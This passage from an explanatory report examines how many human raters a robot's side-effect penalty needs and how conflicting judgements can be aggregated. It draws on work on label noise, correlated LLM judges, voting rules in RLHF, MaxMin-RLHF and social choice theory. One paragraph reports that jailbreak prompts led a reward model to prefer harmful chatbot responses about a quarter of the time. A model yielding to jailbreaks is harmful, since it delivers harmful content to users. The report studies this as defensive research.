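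The chance of a wrong label can also vary from case to case. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate it for each case with the help of a small set of trusted labels, then correct the rest. With 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless", the correction is:

corrected label = (recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Here μ is the chance that a rater misses a harmful action, and ν is the chance that a rater flags a harmless one. If μ is 0.3 and ν is 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes about −0.17. Over many labels, these values average 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one.

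Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, including one about how severely chatbot responses violate safety. On that dataset, a model trained on uncorrected labels explained 65% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 80% after correction and 77% for the best rival method. This is good evidence that the method can undo random errors. But the errors came from software that flipped labels, so the researchers knew which labels were true. When people really disagree, there may be no true label to recover.

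### How a minority becomes noise

Treating value disagreement as random error overrules a minority without anyone deciding to. Suppose 100 people compare driving through a vase with a detour of 3, and none of them makes a mistake. Sixty don't care about the vase and choose to drive through it, while 40 consider its loss severe and choose the detour.

A learner that assumes one shared penalty and noisily rational raters must treat the 40 answers as mistakes. If b is 0.5, it infers that driving through is better by ln(60/40) / 0.5, or about 0.8 points. It therefore sets the penalty for breaking the vase at 2.2, a value nobody holds, and the robot breaks the vase. Changing b changes the penalty but not the robot's route, because the more popular option always gets the higher score. For a single comparison, the model amounts to a majority vote. It doesn't account for the 40 people each losing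 7 points from the robot's choice while the other 60 each gain only 3.

Correcting the labels can remove all of the minority's influence on the penalty. Suppose the trusted labels in the method of Pan and colleagues come from experts who agree with the 60. The software would estimate that raters never miss real harm but flag harmless actions 40% of the time. After correction, each "harmful" label stays at 1 and each "harmless" label becomes −0.67, so the average is 0. The expected penalty is then 0, whereas the uncorrected labels would have given 4, enough to make the agent take the detour. If the experts had agreed with the 40 instead, the same method would have removed the majority's influence.

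An example from Pan and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. They compare two appropriate chatbot responses, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They note that neither quality always matters more, yet they suppose that the "true preference" favours practical help, so the choices of people who value empathy count as noise. The usual test would not reveal the problem, because if the same experts also label the test cases, the model's accuracy will rise as it learns to ignore people who disagree with them.

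Designers can look for value disagreement by changing the length of the detour. If everyone shares one penalty and sometimes slips, more people should choose to drive through as the detour gets longer. If people have two settled views, the share should barely change until the detour is long enough to change someone's mind:

| Penalty for the detour | Would drive through, if all share a penalty of 2.2 and b is 0.5 | Would drive through, if 60 people say "none" and 40 say "severe" |
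|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 92% | 60% |
| 9 | 97% | 60% |

At a detour of 3, the two explanations predict the same split, so more answers to that question would not distinguish them. People in real groups will make mistakes as well as disagree, so it helps to record who gave each answer. If the same people choose the detour at every length, random error is a poor explanation for their answers.

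## How many judgements, from how many people, does a penalty need?

The number of labels a penalty needs depends on why raters disagree. A few extra raters can outvote random mistakes, but adding raters who share a misunderstanding helps little. If people want different things, the designer has to find out how many hold each view, which takes many more people and can still miss a small group. No study appears to have measured how many people a side-effect penalty needs, so the available figures come from calculations, simulations and research on other kinds of label.

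### Raters who slip at random

Suppose everyone would agree on reflection that breaking a certain vase is severe, but each rater clicks "severe" only 80% of the time and otherwise clicks "none". If raters slip independently, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time with three raters, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine. When the detour has a penalty of 3, the robot loses 7 points by missing severe damage, so it loses an average of 1.4 points per vase with one rater, 0.73 with three and 0.41 with five. Going from one rater to three reduces the average loss about twice as much as going from three to five.

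A designer can ask two raters and call in a third only when they differ, which gives the same result as always asking three but uses fewer labels. Two raters differ 32% of the time, so this takes an average of 2.32 labels per case.

Voting helps only if raters are right more often than not. If confusing instructions make each rater right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

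### Raters who make the same mistake

Raters who watch the same clip from an angle that hides the vase will probably all miss the damage. A badly worded instruction can also mislead many of them in the same way. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives what this does to an average of yes-or-no votes. If p is the chance that a rater says "yes", and any two raters' answers have a correlation of r, the variance of the average of n answers is:

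p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent raters, r is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. So n correlated answers give the same variance as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.2, that equivalent number stays below five, however many raters there are.

A correlation of 0.2 would arise, for example, if all the raters gave the same answer in one case out of five, whether right or wrong, and answered independently in the rest. If each rater is still right 80% of the time, the majority does as follows:

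| Raters | Majority right, independent errors | Number of independent raters they are worth at r = 0.2 | Majority right at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 2.1 | 87.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 2.8 | 91.4% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 3.5 | 94.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 5 | 96.0% |

More raters cannot remove the last 4% of errors, but a second camera angle might.

Correlations are much higher among language models that stand in for human raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent models with the same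 individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Changing the prompt made little difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. These figures may be too high, because Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's pool instead of following the same ten people across items, which leaves out the effect of personal habits such as strictness.

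Models are also a poor substitute for people when the aim is to learn how opinion divides. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the split of answers among 32 models with the split among people on three language tasks. The models' answers matched the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels would. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised this to no more than four labels, because averaging cancels the errors particular to each model but not the errors they share.

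### People who want different things

When people have different values, there is no mistake to outvote. The designer is trying to estimate what share of people would call an effect severe, and the approximate 95% margin of error for a random sample is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 40% of people object to a side effect, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with 10 raters and 10 points with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many raters.

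Asking ten people ten times each cannot replace asking 100 people. If nobody makes a mistake or changes their mind, the repeated answers add no information. People who live or work together may also share opinions. With ten raters from each of ten offices, and a correlation of 0.2 between colleagues, the 100 answers would be about as informative as 36 independent ones.

A robot doesn't always need a precise estimate, because it only has to choose a route. With a detour penalty of 3, it again goes around the vase once the share of people saying "severe" passes 30%. The table shows roughly how many raters it takes for the margin to be no wider than the gap between the true share and 30%.

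| People who would say "severe" (the rest say "none") | Raters | Average cost of taking the wrong route |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 points |
| 50% | 24 | 2 points |
| 40% | 92 | 1 point |
| 32% | 2,090 | 0.2 points |

The most evenly split judgements need the most raters but affect the average least, so collecting 2,090 labels to settle the last one would seldom be worth the effort.

An average severity rating can also become stable with fairly few raters, even when their opinions remain far apart. In Rossi and colleagues' survey of robot mistakes, the intraclass correlation was about 0.30 for one person's ratings. It would rise to about 0.81 for the average of ten people's ratings and 0.90 for the average of 21 people's. But an average of 4 on a seven-point scale could mean that everyone chose 4, or that half chose 1 and half chose 7.

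A small group with a strong objection is the easiest to miss. If 5% of people object, five randomly chosen raters will include none of them 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. It takes 59 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one, and 299 if the group makes up 1% of people. Even if the sample includes one, a single objection among 59 raters would barely change the average penalty, and it would lose a majority vote.

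If designers know who is likely to object, they can recruit those people directly. Ten wheelchair users can say more about a cable left across the floor than 59 random raters, who may include no wheelchair users. The sample will then overrepresent this group, which designers should account for when estimating how common the objection is.

Comparing groups also takes more raters than finding a majority. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied how much of the division over toxic or hateful text comes from differences between groups, such as men and women. They found that reliable estimates need no more than 20 raters per comment. Their method needs at least three people in each group, but many datasets have only three to five raters per comment, too few for two such groups. Even 20 randomly chosen raters would include three or more members of a 10% minority only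 32% of the time, so 20 raters per comment suits groups of similar size better than small ones.

Taking a larger sample from the wrong people does not help. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), 80 people judged 50 items, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21). As the researchers drew larger samples from the 80, the distribution of average scores came closer to that of the full group. This had to happen, because larger samples contain more of the same 80 people, and it doesn't show that the 80 represent the users.

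### More cases or more raters per case?

A designer who can afford 1,000 labels could collect one for each of 1,000 cases or ten for each of 100. Covering more cases is usually better for comparing how much damage two robots do on average. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice.

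The reason is clear from the variance of an overall average when the work is evenly shared:

case variance / cases + rater variance / people + leftover variance / total labels

More labels per case do not change the last term if the total stays at 1,000, but they leave fewer cases, which increases the first term. The middle term depends on how many different people take part. Suppose the three variances are 4, 1 and 5 for penalties between 0 and 10:

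| Cases | Labels per case | People | 95% margin for the average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | ±0.65 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | ±0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | ±0.46 |

Having 100 people instead of 10 label the same 1,000 cases therefore cuts the margin by more than half without increasing the total number of labels.

The best split can be very different if the designer wants to know how opinion divides on each case. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), and Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarized the results. They used four collections of labels:

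- 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity
- the 350 chatbot conversations with safety ratings that Oesterling and colleagues also studied
- 4,554 texts that 4,309 people from 21 countries had rated for offensiveness
- 2,000 tweets about jobs, with five raters each

The researchers fitted probability distributions to these labels and used them to simulate human raters and two AI models. Model A answered like the human raters, and model B answered the same way but with some added noise. A good test should show that A is better. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, then checked which combinations gave a statistically significant difference between the models.

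They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy was how often a model's most common answer matched that of the human raters. Total variation was how far the model's split of answers was from theirs. If people split 60–40 and a model splits 80–20, the total variation is 0.2. The table shows the smallest total number of judgements that worked at one noise level, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result with that many judgements. The last row uses invented data with three labels, one more common than the others. This is the closest match to a mix of "none", "mild" and "severe".

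| Data behind the simulation | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Invented, three labels | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 100 |

Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. They also say that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers choose the number of items and the number of raters per item to suit their measure. Covering more items was generally better for accuracy, while using more raters per item was better for total variation.

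The advice about three to five raters therefore applies mainly to researchers who want to measure the range of opinion. The advice also depends on what counts as reliable. For toxic comments and total variation, 120 raters per item gave the clearest evidence that A was better than B, but five per item gave the narrowest confidence interval for the size of the difference.

Using so many raters per item also leaves very few items. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. That may be enough to detect noise added throughout a simulation, but eight household scenes could easily leave out the one side effect a robot gets wrong. Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations on newly collected ratings because, they say, doing so was beyond their budget.

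The simulations also treated the ratings of different items as independent, although one person usually rates many. A strict rater who judges 20 comments makes all 20 look worse. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled real ratings, keeping each batch of 20 comments with the people who had rated it. The smallest total number of ratings that worked for accuracy on toxic comments rose from 500 to 2,500. For a measure of how far a model's split of answers was from people's, the total rose from 500 to 1,000 and the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20. These figures come from simulated comparisons between models, so they aren't targets for a severity survey, but they give designers another reason to record who gave each label.

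### How many labels a model needs to learn from

Google's study was about testing models, but a penalty also needs labels for training. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested how the number of human labels affects what a model learns. The main dataset had 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli took random subsets of those labels, trained a language model on how the answers split, then measured how closely it predicted the split for new pairs and how well it identified the pairs people disagreed about.

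The table shows how much of the possible improvement a model achieved with each number of labels. A model trained only on the majority answer counts as 0%, and one trained on all 100 labels counts as 100%.

| Labels per item | Predicting the split | Identifying disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few labels are enough to roughly estimate what share of people chose the most popular answer, but estimating the shares for less popular answers takes more. The same pattern appeared in chatbot safety ratings, where three labels per item gave 90% of the improvement in predicting how raters split, but only 62% of the improvement in identifying disputed items.

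These results come from real human labels, but a designer who could collect only three per item would probably do worse, because Kohli always used all 100 labels for each item in a separate set to decide when to stop training. The number of items also stayed the same, so the experiment does not show whether labelling more items would have been better.

A few labels per case may be enough if the designer only wants an average penalty. But a robot that should ask its user before doing anything people disagree about has to recognize those cases, and three labels would be a poor basis for that.

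### Choosing which questions to ask

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says it is crucial to reduce the number of questions, because human answers are expensive. It recommends techniques from active learning, in which the software chooses which examples people label. Anand and colleagues' system does this with a limited number of questions by looking for the states and feedback formats likely to provide the most information.

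Suppose a robot can ask for 40 labels about spills on four kinds of floor. People agree about three of the floors, but 40% object to spills on the fourth. With ten labels for each floor, the 95% margin of error for the disputed floor is about 30 percentage points. If the robot instead asks for three labels on each floor and uses the other 28 on the disputed one, that floor gets 31 labels and its margin falls to about 17 points.

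This saving risks missing a minority's objections. If 5% of people strongly object to spills on one of the other floors, there is an 86% chance that none of the first three labels comes from them. If so, the labels will all agree and the robot will stop asking about that floor. With ten labels, the chance of missing them is still 60%. Designers can reduce the risk by reserving some questions for cases that look settled and putting them to people who have not answered before.

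Like Zhang and colleagues' robot, this one can skip questions whose answers would not change its route. If its labels already show that 90% of people call an effect severe, and the detour is short, another label will make no difference. But another label may matter if someone moves the furniture and the detour becomes much longer.

### What 500 answers could teach a robot

Choosing good questions saves few judgements if each answer applies to only one square of the floor. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein showed this in simulations for their 2021 paper. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) was the source of their box-pushing problem and feedback method. A robot had to push a box across a 15-by-15 grid. Each move took one unit of time and had a 10% chance of slipping to the right. Pushing the box over a rug or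 knocking over a vase had a penalty of 5, but the robot did not know about these penalties.

The robot followed the fastest route while a simulated person approved or rejected its actions, with a budget of 500 for feedback. It then planned a new route without any of the rejected actions. If the new route was too slow, it ignored the feedback and kept the old one, because its task took priority.

The robot received feedback only on the actions it took. The state recorded the robot's position and whether it was pushing the box, which makes 450 states, each with several possible actions. When the person rejected one way of crossing the rug, the robot often chose another that was just as bad or worse, because nobody had rejected that one yet. Averaged over 100 trials, the robot did no better with this feedback than with none.

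A second version of the robot used the same kind of feedback to train a classifier that predicted which other actions would cause side effects. The robot ruled those actions out too, and this did reduce side effects. The benefit came from generalizing to situations that the person had not judged.

Generalizing also makes it more practical to ask many people. If 59 people each labelled all 450 states once, they would produce 26,550 labels. The vase world has only two features, vase and carpet, which give four kinds of case, so 59 labels for each kind come to 236. The designer may therefore not need many raters for each individual scene. But with ten yes-or-no features, 59 labels for every combination would come to 60,416.

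The simulation can't show how many labels real people would have to give. The simulated person applied one standard and made no mistakes, and all the side effects had the same penalty.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also tested an alternative that needs no penalty labels. The robot showed a simulated user examples of its planned route, and the user could change the room, for instance by moving the vase to a corner or covering the rug with a protective sheet. After seeing at most five examples, the user could choose a change that prevented the side effect without altering the robot's route. This worked better than either kind of feedback, but the user had to know what was at risk and be willing to move it.

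## How can conflicting judgements be combined into one penalty?

Sometimes nobody can move the vase out of the robot's way, and collecting more labels only confirms that people disagree about it. The software then needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's judgements into one label or penalty. Suppose 60 of 100 people put the loss of a vase at 0, the other 40 put it at 10, and a detour costs each of them 3. Whether the vase survives depends on the rule, and under some rules on how many people object:

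| Rule | Penalty if 40 object | What the robot does | Penalty if 20 object | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | Takes the detour | 2 | Breaks the vase |
| Median | 0 | Breaks the vase | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| Majority label | 0 | Breaks the vase | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| Maximum | 10 | Takes the detour | 10 | Takes the detour |

Suppose a robot can either break a vase or take a detour around it. In a group of 100 people, each objector loses 10 points if the vase breaks, and everyone loses 3 points if the robot takes the detour. Using the mean penalty selects the route with the lower total loss. With 40 objectors, the group loses 400 points if the vase breaks and 300 if the robot takes the detour, so the robot takes the detour. With 20 objectors, the group loses 200 points if the vase breaks, so the robot breaks it. Using the maximum penalty still sends the robot around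 the vase, which leaves the 20 objectors better off by 7 points each (140 in total) and the other 80 people worse off by 3 points each (240 in total).

The median and the most common label can give different penalties when people use all three labels. If 40 people say "none", 30 say "mild" and 30 say "severe", the most common label gives a penalty of 0, but the median gives 5, so the robot takes the detour.

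### What each rule assumes about people

Taking the mean assumes that a 10 from one person is the same loss as a 10 from anyone else, and that two people's 5s equal one person's 10. Taking the median or the maximum requires knowing only whose loss is greater, not by how much. A majority vote between the two routes doesn't require comparing losses between people, because each person only says which route they prefer.

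The maximum is also very sensitive to rating errors, and more so as the number of raters grows. If each of 50 raters has a 2% chance of clicking "severe" by mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, and the robot will then avoid something nobody minds.

People can exploit some of these rules by exaggerating. Suppose the 40 objectors really think breaking the vase deserves a mild penalty of 5. The mean is then 2, and the robot breaks the vase. If all 40 report 10 instead, the mean rises to 4 and they get the detour they wanted. The other 60 cannot lower the mean in response, because they already report 0.

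Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) show in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* why the median resists dishonest ratings. In their example, a rater thinks a chatbot's response deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. An honest 3 would make the mean 5 and the median 6. A dishonest 0 would lower the mean to 4, closer to the rater's 3, but leave the median at 6.

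If the penalty is the highest reported rating, one person can change the robot's choice by exaggerating. If one route breaks Ana's cup, which she rates at 5, and the other breaks Ben's, which he rates at 6, the robot breaks Ana's. If she reports 7 instead, it breaks Ben's.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much damage lying about preferences can do when an agent learns from k people. In the worst case, one person can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But a method that never rewards lying may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total welfare, because it must either always follow one fixed person's preferences or always choose between the same two options, and either can suit the group very badly.

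Their compromise is to estimate each person's preferences separately, take the median weight for each feature, and plan cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. People gain little by lying if they answer enough questions and the agent can control each feature independently. But taking the median also means ignoring strong feelings that are sincere. In the 60–40 case, for example, the median weight on the vase is 0.

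### Counting reliable raters more

So far every rater has counted equally. If some are careless, a designer may want to give more weight to the careful ones, even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the classic method for this in 1979. It first treats the majority label in each case as true and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

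In the simplest version, with two equally common labels, a rater who is right with probability q gets this weight:

weight = ln[q / (1 − q)]

A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One careful rater therefore outvotes three careless ones, which is sensible if the raters differ only in how careful they are.

Problems arise when the raters differ in values. Suppose five raters label how bad it would be to break each of 100 objects. They agree on 80, calling 40 "none" and 40 "severe". The other 20 are keepsakes, which Ana and Ben label "severe" and the other three label "none". The software accepts the majority label, so Ana and Ben appear to have raised false alarms about 20 of the 60 objects now classed as "none", while the other three appear to have made no mistakes. In the next round it gives those three even more weight,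 and it ends up assigning a probability close to 1 to "none" for the keepsakes. The mean of the keepsake labels would have been 4, enough to justify a detour of 3.

Unequal weights also break a democratic norm called anonymity, under which the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that norm should apply to feedback for AI. A lower weight seems easier to justify for a rater who fails questions with obvious answers than for one who often disagrees with the majority.

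### Does averaging experts give the right answer?

Designers can also rely on experts alone and average their scores. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* is a good test of this idea. After a 90-minute session in which they discussed practice cases, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. They used eight five-point scales with written definitions. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how clearly the response set out the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. For the average of all three raters, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.56.

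Interviews explain the lowest figure. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores for those 163 responses gives a 3, which matches neither standard. By the usual formula, averaging about 95 such raters would give a reliability of 0.9, but the result would mainly reflect how common each standard is among psychiatrists.

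The evidence is weaker for the other scales. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot distinguish lasting differences between psychiatrists from inconsistency in each one's ratings. If most responses were about equally good, the correlations would be low even among psychiatrists who nearly agreed. The researchers define 5 as the best score on every scale but later interpret high scores on the two harm scales as more harm, so they may be wrong to describe one psychiatrist as the strictest throughout. They call their result an existence proof and say others need to repeat it with more experts.

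Still, the psychiatrists disagreed more about suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about ADHD (0.46), so an average may be least meaningful where mistakes are most serious. The researchers call averaging a "policy choice". They recommend that experts state their approach before rating, and that wide disagreement trigger more cautious behaviour or human review.

### Choosing a jury

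When the answer depends on who is asked, a designer can at least be open about whose judgements count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new online comment. The designer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women. The software fills the seats many times with matching people from the dataset, averages each jury's predicted ratings and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

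Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original dataset implied, and using these juries changed 14% of the decisions. The model that predicted each juror's ratings had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one rating for everybody. These results show that the make-up of the jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

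Whoever chooses the jury can determine the result. With four objectors on a jury of 12, the mean penalty for the vase is 3.3 and the robot takes the detour. With three, it is 2.5 and the robot breaks the vase, so a designer who wants a faster robot only has to replace one objector. Allocating seats by gender or age may also do little to represent the objectors, since people in the same group often disagree. Seats for the owner, a guest and whoever cleans up might represent the relevant interests better.

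### The voting rule inside ordinary preference learning

An AI system trained on people's judgements combines them by some rule, even if its designers never chose one. Many systems, especially chatbots, learn from comparisons in which people pick the better of two outputs. The software usually fits one score to each output, on the assumption that raters tend to pick the higher-scoring output but sometimes err at random. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ in ways the software doesn't record, these scores rank the outputs by Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a score that can vary freely for each output.

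With only two routes, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, and the robot breaks the vase. Now suppose the designer also shows people a longer detour that costs 5:

| Route | Preferred to the direct route | Preferred to the short detour | Preferred to the long detour | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, breaking the vase | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short detour | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
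| Long detour | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short detour now wins, although nobody has changed their mind and the long detour is nobody's first choice. If the designer adds a fourth clip, in which the robot breaks the vase slightly more slowly, the direct route wins again by 73% to 60%, so the choice of clips decides the robot's route.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for near-duplicates like the fourth clip. The software gives less weight to options that closely resemble others, but someone has to define how close is close enough. The paper also notes that many developers replace the answers for each pair with the majority's choice before training. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head votes an option wins. In the table, the direct route wins both of its votes, so this step alone would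 make the robot break the vase.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. If the 40 objectors each put the vase at 4 points, the group loses 160 points when it breaks, less than the 300 it loses from the short detour. If they each put it at 10, the group loses 400 when it breaks. The objectors would choose the short detour over breaking the vase in both cases, so the designer cannot learn from that question which route is better for the group. A second question about the long detour would help, because only people who put the vase at more than 5 would still choose to go around. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, but Halpern and colleagues cite research in which two comparisons per person are enough under certain conditions.

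A minority with a lot at stake can lose out as a result. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This helps the well-off users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

### Learning the spread of opinion

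Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each option. Ideally, it would give the vase a 60% chance of a penalty of 0 and a 40% chance of 10, which a designer could distinguish from a penalty of 4 that everybody accepts.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset that mixed two kinds of comparison. Some raters had picked the more helpful chatbot response, and others the less harmful one. The method was not given this information but still detected the difference. In one version, the options themselves explained 53% of the estimated variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone.

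They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of these prompts. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13.4% by judging each response by the 1st percentile of its estimated scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Without this cautious scoring, the same version preferred the harmful response for 32.1% of the prompts, so estimating the spread of scores was not enough by itself.

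A side-effect penalty based on the same percentile would work almost like the maximum. The robot would go around the vase even if only 2% of people objected to breaking it. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Newer methods try to preserve disagreement in other ways. Halpern and colleagues describe one from 2025 that trains a small set of scoring models whose combined choices reproduce the split among people. Another, Nash learning from human feedback, searches for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a vote. When each person gives one comparison, it limits the worst-case loss of total welfare about as well as any method can. But if one option beats every other by a majority, it always chooses that option, so the robot would still break the vase.

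Choosing at random in proportion to people's opinions works better for a chatbot than for a robot. A chatbot can express a minority's view in 40% of its responses, but if a robot takes the detour on 40% of its trips, the vase has only a 1% chance of surviving five trips.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) is based on the egalitarian idea that a society should do as much as it can for whoever is worst off. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's comparisons.) The method learns a separate reward for each group, then seeks the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest expected reward without moving too far from the original model. If the robot breaks the vase, the worst-off group loses 10, and if it takes the detour, every group loses 3. The robot therefore takes the detour, whether the objectors make up 40% of people or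 1%.

Unlike using the maximum penalty, this approach also accounts for who suffers from the detour. If the delay caused one resident a loss of 12 because they were waiting for medicine, the robot would break the vase.

The rule can fail to distinguish between routes when one group is badly off whatever the robot does. Suppose some people hate having a robot in the house and are the worst-off group on either route, with a loss of 12. The rule then no longer favours the route that spares the vase. A designer can fix this by comparing the next-worst-off groups whenever the worst-off groups lose the same amount on both routes.

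The result also depends on how the designer divides people into groups. If the groups are based on age and 20% of each group objects, every group loses an average of 2 when the vase breaks. The robot then drives through, as it would under the mean. People also have a reason to exaggerate, since a group that appears worse off gets more protection. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF does not prevent this.

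*MPO* (2025), a later method for mixing different preferences after training, connects max-min with the more common approach of adding up the groups' rewards with fixed weights. Max-min amounts to choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights, so the weight shifts to whichever group is doing worst instead of being set in advance by the designer.

### Counting the people affected

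Equal votes make less sense when a side effect barely affects some of the voters. Suppose a resident's judgement counts ten times as much as an outsider's. If the 40 objectors are the residents, the weighted mean penalty is 400 / (40 + 6), or 8.7, and the robot takes the detour. If the other 60 people are the residents, it is 40 / (60 + 4), or 0.6, and the robot breaks the vase.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put weights like these, which they call caring coefficients, directly into an agent's reward. Leaving out a discount for future rewards, the agent maximizes:

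α₁ × its own reward + Σ αᵢ × expected future reward of agent i

The second part measures how well the others can do after the agent has finished. In one example, the shortest path to an exit runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. The agent walks through the garden if the coefficient for the owner is 0, and goes around if it is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent spends 50 points building a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. A large coefficient for one person can therefore leave another worse off.

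In a second example, the agent plays with a doll and must then leave it somewhere for the other agents. If it considers the average, it puts the doll near most of them. If it considers the worst case, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. If it counts only the losses it causes, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

These simulations give the agent a list of what the others might want, but a household robot would have to learn this. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that nobody has an easy way to choose coefficients that correct for this. Some of those affected, such as small children and animals, can't give feedback, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that someone may have to represent them.

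### Can social choice theory settle the matter?

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Conitzer and colleagues argue that it should guide how AI systems use conflicting feedback. Developers already combine people's preferences, often through a procedure that is hard to inspect, and social choice theorists have long studied how such procedures go wrong. One proposal is to have a panel rank the options, then merge the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training. Another is to predict how a representative sample of people would rate each option, then combine the predictions. The researchers expect the results to be fairer, better informed and more widely accepted, but their paper sets out an agenda and doesn't test this.

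The theory can show what each voting rule does without establishing which one is right. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each put a different option first.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that the theory's impossibility theorems rule out a single democratic solution. The first is Arrow's theorem. It says that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always do all of the following:

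- rank A above B if everyone does
- rank A and B using only people's preferences between those two
- produce a consistent order
- avoid giving one person all the power

Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can train an AI system while treating all raters equally.

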